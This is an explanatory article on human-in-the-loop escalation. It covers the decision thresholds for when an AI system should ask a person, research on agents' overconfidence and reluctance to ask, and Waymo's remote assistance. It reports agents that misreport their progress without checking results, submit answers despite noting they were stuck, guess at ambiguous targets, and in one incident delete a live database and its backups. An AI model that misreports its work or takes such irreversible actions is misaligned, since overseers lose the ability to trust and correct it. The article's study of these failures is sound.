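# Human-in-the-loop escalation: whether AI systems that hand unsolved problems to people keep humans in control

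## What escalation to a human is and why designers rely on it

In human-in-the-loop escalation, an automated system handles the cases it can resolve. When it can't resolve one, it stops and passes the decision, or a question about it, to a person. Customer-service chatbots work this way, as do bank programs that hold a suspicious payment until a clerk has reviewed it, driverless cars that request advice from a remote control room, and AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run code, send messages or spend money. Designers present escalation as a way to automate most of a job while people keep control of it, and lawmakers require human oversight of this general kind for some AI systems.

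Engineers define escalation more strictly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as interrupting the agent, routing the decision to a "higher-authority adjudicator" and resuming only when that adjudicator responds. The adjudicator may be a person, another agent with wider permissions, or an automatic workflow. Only escalation to a person bears on human control. It puts a human in the loop, so the system cannot proceed until the person responds. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and may intervene. One product can combine the two, since a system that has halted on one case usually continues with the others.

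### Approval, monitoring and audit

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one specific action that the system has already chosen. Escalation usually leaves more open, such as which of two approaches to take or what a vague instruction meant. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list what agents ask people for in practice, including missing information, login credentials, help with conflicts between policies, and judgements for which somebody has to accept responsibility. The list also includes approval of irreversible actions, so the categories overlap. Approval seems to account for fewer requests than other kinds of escalation, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work without an interruption from the user. It stopped to offer a choice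 between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify an incomplete request in 13%, and for approval or confirmation in 11%.

A textbook rule shows how designers blend the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first lists approval gates and escalation criteria separately, then joins them:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

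The system asks a person instead of acting when $p_{\text{success}}$, its own estimate of its chance of success, is below the escalation threshold $\tau_{\text{conf}}$. It also asks when an action is on $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$, a list of actions that nobody can undo, or would exceed the spending limit $B_{\text{auto}}$. These last two conditions apply however confident the system is, and ordinary code can check them.

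Zhu and Cai give the usual reason for not having a person approve everything, which is that confirming every action can destroy the value of delegating. Claude Code nonetheless required users to approve each action by hand by default in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automatic classifier that checks each action without prompting the user replaced that default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

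A person who monitors a system must notice problems herself, whereas escalation relies on the machine to notice them. Auditing happens after a decision has taken effect, when an auditor can still correct the rule for next time or compensate someone.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agent autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Escalation best fits the consultant role, in which the agent plans and carries out the work but asks the user for preferences, expert knowledge or something only the user has, such as a password. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can build a very capable agent that must still consult its user before each step.

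### Machines that stop and call a worker

Factories used escalation long before software did. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota, developed a power loom that stopped itself when the weft thread broke. Toyota traces jidoka, one of the two pillars of its production system, to his looms. The term loosely means "automation with a human touch". When a machine detects an abnormality, it stops itself and a display board called an andon lights up to alert a worker, so workers don't have to watch machines that are running well. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. According to O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, from a book on the Toyota system, the board shows green in normal running, yellow when a worker calls for help and red when the line has to stop, and workers "should not be afraid to stop the line".

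The company saves labour, and quality improves because a stopped machine makes no more defective parts. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* adds that the system also benefits workers by freeing them from continuous watching to do tasks that need skill and judgement.

Much of this applies to AI, but designers of AI systems cannot count on some of the factory's advantages. A simple device can detect a broken thread, while a language model's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. Stopping a loom also harms nobody. Finally, Toyota requires people to learn to do the job smoothly by hand, and to recognise abnormalities, before they build that recognition into a machine. The worker who responds to the andon signal therefore belongs to an organisation whose people know how to do the job without the machine.

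### The design argument

Designers use escalation to reserve scarce human attention for the cases that are hard for machines. Most cases in most jobs are routine, and machines handle these quickly and cheaply. If the machine's uncertainty is a fair guide to its mistakes, a person who reviews only the uncertain cases will catch a large share of the errors for a small share of the effort. And because a person decides those cases, someone is still accountable for them.

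Some evidence supports the premise that an AI system can tell when it is in doubt. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and the finding does not show that Claude Code asked in the cases where it would otherwise have gone wrong.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller trial, which Alibaba ran on its online marketplace Taobao in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers. An AI agent took the standardised chats of a randomly chosen group, but each chat had a designated worker who remained responsible for completing it. Workers could watch the chats and step in, but they had little capacity to watch, so an algorithm also flagged chats at risk and handed them over. Of 11,069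 chats that the agent began, it finished 35% alone. The algorithm escalated 44.1% because the customer's problem exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Workers took over the remaining 12.3% on their own judgement.

In the first of those groups, the design worked largely as its advocates would hope. Escalated chats took 19.1% longer than similar chats that a human handled from the start, but customers' ratings and how often they returned with the same problem did not differ significantly. The workers also did slightly better on chats that never went to the AI, apparently because they could give them more attention. Chats that the algorithm escalated because of frustration went badly, with ratings almost one point lower on a five-point scale. The agent was a 2024 system, and newer ones would presumably hand over fewer chats, so the proportions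 matter less than the finding that a handover can preserve quality when the problem is technical.

### Meaningful human control

Control is a stronger idea than good service, and the phrase most often used for it, meaningful human control, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaigning organisation Article 36 objected that the UK government had promised weapons would always remain under human control without defining control. A human sets some parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 thought that plainly insufficient. It asked that each individual attack involve adequate information for the operator about the target and the likely effects, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing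 a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from states including the US and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty in November 2026. A group of experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

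Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, and borrow the example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person has causal influence but no understanding and no real options. On their account, control requires two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

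Suppose a bank's screening program holds an elderly customer's £9,000 transfer to an account she has never paid before. The program's fraud estimate is inconclusive, so it passes the payment to a clerk, who can release it, refuse it or telephone the customer.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the result would have changed appropriately had the facts been different. A payment should stop if a swindler has talked the customer into it, but go through if she is paying her builder. The test applies to the program and the clerk together. The program may register only the amount and the new account number, but a clerk who telephones the customer can find out about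 the builder and let the payment through. A system can also give good results by tracking the wrong thing, like the image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A bank program that escalated only large payments would have this fault, since it would track the size of the transfer and miss small swindles.

Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets two conditions. She must understand, or be able to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. She must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her accountable for those effects. The clerk meets both conditions if she knows what the fraud estimate is based on and that the decision is hers. But suppose the program's engineers know its estimates are poor for elderly customers and assume the clerk will catch the errors, while the clerk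 knows she is accountable but trusts the estimate. Each then meets only one of the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

On this account, a person does not have to decide at the moment of action, because the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. Other writers on weapons disagree and want a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Escalation falls between these positions. A person makes a timely decision on each payment that the program holds, but control over the thousands it releases without human review has to come from whoever set the escalation threshold.

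### Five conditions

For the person to control the outcome of a case that needs her, five things have to be true of it.

1. The system recognises the problem. If the program scores a fraudulent payment as safe, the clerk never sees it. Much depends on calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
2. The request reaches someone in time, with the information needed to answer it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions wait for the same person, so that a question an agent could have answered itself may delay one that needs a human. When no answer comes, a system needs a safe stop, a low-risk state that it can enter by itself. A held payment comes close to one, whereas a car that halts in moving traffic may not.
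3. That person judges independently. The threat here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Zhu and Cai warn that people may grow used to requests, or wave through a recommendation that the agent has framed confidently.
4. The person has the skill to decide the case, and has not lost it through deskilling, the decay of an ability after a machine takes over the work. Wang and colleagues name this risk for workers who only supervise the AI and no longer serve customers themselves.
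5. The person has authority, and the answer takes effect. A refusal that arrives after the money has left changes nothing. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that treats its user as a consultant may offer no way to take direct control of the work.

Control fails if any one of the five conditions fails. A clerk's expertise, for example, does not help if she never sees the payment. If each condition held independently in 95 cases out of 100, all five would hold in only about 77. Real failures are probably not independent, since an unusual case is harder both for the program to recognise and for the clerk to judge.

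The main objection, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised in 1983, is that automating routine cases takes away the practice people need for hard ones. Escalation may then leave people to take the blame for decisions they have neither the skill nor the time to make.

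## How a system decides when to ask

A system that can either act or ask needs a rule for choosing between them, and the standard rule compares what each choice is likely to cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $c_\ell$ the cost of a review, which is mostly the reviewer's time. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is therefore $(1-p)\,c_w$, while a review costs $c_\ell$ whether or not the system was right. Asking is cheaper when

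$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

The expression on the right is the escalation threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the system should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, 90% if ten times as much, and 98% if fifty times as much.

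When the stakes are high, the threshold is so close to certainty that the rule saves little labour. Suppose the bank loses the whole £9,000 if its screening program releases a fraudulent transfer, and the clerk's review costs £5. The threshold is then about 99.94%, so the program would have to ask about nearly every payment of that size. For a £20 payment, the threshold would be 75%. To follow the rule, a program therefore needs an estimate of the possible loss in each case as well as of its chance of being right. The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right and always available, which is not true of any real reviewer.

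### Chow's reject option

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs, which sort inputs into classes. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the reject option, which allows a program to decline to classify an input. With two classes, Chow's rule sets two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The program chooses the positive class if its probability is above 0.8, the negative class if it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same choice as 0.96, so a program can follow the rule without exact probabilities, as long as it knows which side of each cut-off they fall on.

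Researchers also call this selective prediction. They judge a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and by its accuracy on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, but it improves accuracy only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In a related method, learning to defer, developers train the system and its handover rule together so that the rule can account for what the expert is good at.

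*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns of the same problem when developers estimate confidence scores from data, as they always do for language models.

### Asking a stronger model first

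The adviser need not be a person. Developers already build cascades, in which a cheap model tries first and a more expensive one takes over if the result looks poor. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, extends the idea to a junior model that hands over partway through its own answer. If the senior model is right with probability $q$, escalation costs $\gamma$ and a wrong answer costs $L$, then at the end of its work the junior should escalate when its chance of being right is below

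$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

If the senior is always right, $q = 1$ and the rule is the same as Chow's. When the senior is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, because a fallible adviser is less worth asking. Shaikh's simplest version of the rule also raises the threshold when much of the work remains, because an early handover avoids the work of the remaining steps.

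In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. At equal cost, handing over partway through an answer gave better results than finishing the answer and then deciding whether to hand over. The test confirmed two of the three predictions Shaikh had registered beforehand.

A stronger model costs less than a clerk and is available at all hours, so a designer has good reason to put one between the first system and the person. The person then receives fewer trivial questions, but no human decides the cases that the stronger model settles. If both models are confident in the same wrong answer, the case never reaches a person. Models trained on similar data may well share such errors.

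### What overconfidence costs

So far we have assumed that $p$ is known, but in practice the system has only an estimate of it. If the estimate is too high, the system acts when it should ask. Suppose an error costs four times as much as a review, so the threshold is 75%, and the system overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points. The table shows costs in units of one review.

| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | What the system does |
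|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1.6 | 1 | asks |
| 65% | 75% | 1.4 | 1 | acts |
| 70% | 80% | 1.2 | 1 | acts |
| 75% | 85% | 1.0 | 1 | acts |
| 80% | 90% | 0.8 | 1 | acts |

The system keeps acting until its true chance of being right falls to 65%, where acting costs an average of 1.4 reviews and asking would cost 1. The same ten-point overconfidence does more damage when errors are more expensive. If an error costs as much as fifty reviews, the system should ask below 98%, but it keeps acting down to a true 88%, where acting costs an average of six reviews. Underconfidence also wastes money, because the system asks about cases it could have handled, but a reviewer at least sees those cases.

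DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove in general that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. They also ran the fullest experiment on whether language models follow the threshold rule. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a human.

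To separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju usually included a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case. For example, the hint might be that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then found the level of accuracy at which each model escalated half the time and called this its implicit threshold.

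All eight models escalated less as the accuracy given in the hint rose, but their implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Size did not explain the differences. Qwen's larger model had a higher threshold than its smaller one (81% against 56%), while OpenAI's smaller model had the higher threshold of its pair (91% against 53%). A company that replaced one model with another from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how often the system escalates to its staff.

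DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. This method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy and not its caution. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

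Prompting helped mainly when it both stated the cost ratio and let the model reason at length. With errors four times as costly as reviews, the smaller Qwen model chose the lower-cost action in 62.0% of cases with neither change. Stating the ratio alone raised this to 63.9%, and reasoning alone left it almost unchanged at 61.9%, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

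Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, computed the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in essentially 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training. When they removed the hint, the share of correct choices on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

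So the training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate how often its own answers are right. An organisation with good records could supply that number for familiar kinds of case, but not for unfamiliar ones, where a person's judgement matters most. The experiment was also easier than real work, because it used yes-or-no decisions and fixed costs, and treated whatever the human had decided as the correct answer. The models predate the leading ones of late 2026, which may estimate their own accuracy better.

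### Confidence on longer tasks

An agent's work can run to hundreds of steps, and estimating its success is harder than judging a single prediction. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If an error does four times as much harm as the burden of a human review, an agent should ask when its chance of success is below 75%. An agent that succeeded 22% of the time but stated 77% on every task would never ask, and its errors would do an expected harm per task equal to the burden of about 3.1 reviews.

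Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than the standard review of the finished work, although the differences were not always significant. Calibration was best when Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work was correct.

Using a second agent to decide when to ask a person is not always reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read another agent's data analysis and estimated how often repeating it with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none. Most estimates lay between 30 and 70 out of 100, so a system that asked a person whenever the estimate fell below 75 would have asked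 about almost every analysis, while a threshold of 25 would have led it to ask about almost none.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, shows one way such confidence arises. An agent reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17 and the baseline it was supposed to beat scored 3,395. It had just changed the code or launched a job, and had not checked the results. An escalation rule that relied on the agent's reports would not have called anyone.

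### How often a working agent asks

Experiments like these use tasks that researchers chose. The largest body of evidence on ordinary work is Anthropic's February 2026 study of about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. As tasks became harder, the agent's questions increased faster than users' interruptions. On the most complex goals, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post on the study by the software company Cosmic.

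Claude Code stopped to offer choices, clarify requests and seek approval, but also to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of stops) and to request missing credentials or access (12%). An agent can hardly overlook a missing password, because it cannot continue without one, so those stops are poor evidence that it knows when its own reasoning is weak. Users' reasons for interrupting are at least as informative. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In many of those cases, the user had presumably noticed something the agent had not thought to ask about. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

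Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention.

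That is plausible, but Anthropic also gives other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Newcomers approved more actions partly because the default settings at the time required it. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, since anyone can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic doubts that the pattern would develop as quickly in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

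Data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models show less human involvement in harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong times, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. To measure whether the questions are well chosen, researchers have to know in advance what information the agent is missing.

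### When information is missing

In 2026, several teams tested whether agents ask for help when they need it by deliberately removing information from tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five added gaps (missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions). Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions that addressed one of these gaps. Leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given full information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

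Part of that collapse comes from the scoring, because an agent could pass a task only by closing every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each gap would find all four in a typical task only about 13% of the time. The more direct measures are recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. On database tasks, recall was 14.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. No model reached 50% recall on programming tasks, where an agent can always make a plausible guess based on general engineering habits.

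The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely detected that information was missing and proceeded on wrong beliefs. Claude detected it more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of $p$ would not fix that problem, because the agent was already in doubt and still did not ask.

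An agent also can't settle the matter by asking everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps show up only once work has begun. But answers can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing fact about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned the fact a tenth of the way through and to only 50% at three tenths, and it did not rise at all at seven tenths. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway. When agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.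 The first question came, on average, 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The threshold rule also predicts that a system will ask more when an error would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread to shared systems and be impossible to undo. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would not, so the possible damage hardly affected whether they acted.

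Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of four branches the user meant, while danger alone does not. Agents did ask more as the target became vaguer. Even so, when the target was vaguest they often guessed, and 75.1% of the runs in which they acted affected something the user had not meant. The models were fairly small, and Ji and colleagues had turned off confirmation of individual actions, so these rates do not predict accidents in a supervised workplace.

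How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. In the same experiment, one OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% under another. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When information was missing or ambiguous, agents asked in about 9–11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. A designer who adopts the rule therefore has to test the whole product, not only the model.

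Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. On *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, the best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that it could not infer from the user's history and could get only by asking. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users phrased the same tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. The nine models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not restore the performance it had lost, which suggests that the difficulty is in finding the right question as well as in being willing to ask.

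### Rewards for finishing

One explanation for this guessing is that developers reward it. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks provide complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked. Reviewers for *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs by four models on tasks where the user's request did not clearly identify an item. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two still fitted the request. In only three had the agent received an answer from the user that settled the choice. A score based on final results would count all 78 runs as equally good.

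Training can create the same incentive. Suppose nobody answers an agent's questions during training, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Stopping to ask gets no reward, while a guess with a 10% chance of success gets 0.1 on average, so training will favour the guess.

If questions get answered but carry a penalty, the size of the penalty sets an escalation threshold, whether or not the developer intends it to. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) presents a method for training a model that describes images to a second model. A correct final answer earned 1 if the second model needed no clarification and 0.7 if it did. The lower reward was meant to make the first description complete, which is sensible when there will be only one. But if a developer gave the same reward to an agent that asks people, and people always answered correctly, the agent would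 do best to guess whenever its chance of being right was above 70%, whether it was handling a £20 payment or a £9,000 one.

When researchers reward good questions instead, agents ask better ones. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that addressed a real gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and succeeded at more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. *SpeakRL* (2025) likewise reports that rewarding only the quality of clarification led to more completed tasks. An agent trained by the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases.

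This is good evidence that developers can train systems to ask. It is weaker evidence that completion rewards caused the shortage of questions, because a new reward could help even if the shortage had another cause. Ji and colleagues also argue that completion rewards are to blame, but they did not test this. The explanation still seems likely, because it fits the incentives and the direction of the errors.

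### Errors the system does not suspect

Better training can reduce confident errors, but no threshold can send the remaining ones to a person without also sending the correct decisions made with the same confidence. Suppose the bank's program is perfectly calibrated and handles 1,000 payments. It is 95% sure about 900 of them and 60% sure about the other 100. With a threshold of 75%, the clerk reviews the 100 doubtful payments and can correct the 40 errors among them. The other 900 contain 45 errors that she never sees. To catch those, the bank would have to raise the threshold above 95%, and she would then have to review all 1,000 payments.

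Poor calibration makes this worse. If a swindler persuades a customer to pay from her own phone with her own password, the payment looks ordinary. If the program assigns a 99% probability that such payments are genuine, even a threshold of 98% will let them through. The clerk cannot discover the problem from her own work, because she sees only the cases the program flagged as uncertain. She may correct every error she is shown and conclude that the arrangement works well, until customers complain.

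Huang and colleagues tested agents on tasks whose instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on using certain data. The agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same as the 77.0% they completed with full instructions. But they kept to the unstated restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when the restrictions were stated, and no run with an unstated restriction both completed the task and respected its limits. Because the agents seldom asked questions, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering all of them would have raised the share of runs that did both to only about 3%. The test is harsh, because an agent has little chance of guessing a rule that nobody mentioned. But people leave rules unmentioned all the time when they delegate work, and nothing seems wrong to the agent when they do.

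Conditions that ignore confidence, such as a list of irreversible actions or a spending limit, catch confident errors that a confidence threshold misses, provided the errors fall into a category that somebody thought of in advance. For the most dangerous commands, Ji and colleagues recommend going further and having the operating system block them until someone outside the agent confirms. They cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. Such a block would have required a person to confirm the deletion, however confident the agent was.

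## Getting the question to a person in time

Driverless taxis are a demanding test of whether a machine's question can reach a person in time for the answer to matter, because a car in traffic may have only seconds, while a held payment can wait an hour for the clerk. The companies that run these taxis rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice when it requests help, and the car continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, by contrast, the remote person operates the car.

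### How remote assistance works

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its cars' requests for human help to phoning a friend. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and contacts a human assistant to find out which lane is closed. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a car may request help as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or occupied, while others are for a way around an obstacle.

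Assistants wait in a common pool rather than watching particular cars, and software assigns each request to a free assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras, and also sees a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it. The video is important because the three-dimensional picture presumably repeats any mistake the car has made about its surroundings.

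The assistant may answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a certain lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, the assistant guides a car on a narrow, blocked street into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to make room for a truck. The car checks each suggestion against its own sensors and can reject it or wait. In another example, the car waits before taking a proposed path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

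Waymo says that it has never used remote driving. Its closest tool lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre that the car has proposed, and Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

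Whether remote assistance puts a human in the loop depends on whether the car can proceed without an answer. A Waymo car continues to make decisions while it waits, and the company says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. In those cases the car didn't need the person. But if a car stays where it is until the answer comes, the person is fully in the loop, and any traffic stuck behind the car has to wait too.

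Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

These delays include only the time a signal takes to travel. At 35 mph, a car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but more than 150 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to look at the video and reply. Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". For this reason, the company does not use assistants to avoid collisions, and the car has to do that alone. Control depends on how long a request waits for a free assistant and how long the assistant takes to understand it, but Waymo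 publishes neither figure.

The fleet is also growing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

### The school bus in Austin

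*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which a Waymo car sent an appropriate question but received the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

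The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the answer came. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

That sequence is established, largely from video, but the NTSB has not determined why the assistant said "No" or whether the car should have rejected her answer. She may have misread the video, received a poor or outdated image, or misunderstood the question, and the published facts do not make any one of these explanations more likely than the others. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

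Still, the incident shows a limit to the safeguard that Waymo and its competitors emphasise, the car's ability to reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help with something it cannot identify, it may have little basis for rejecting the answer, so the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs help.

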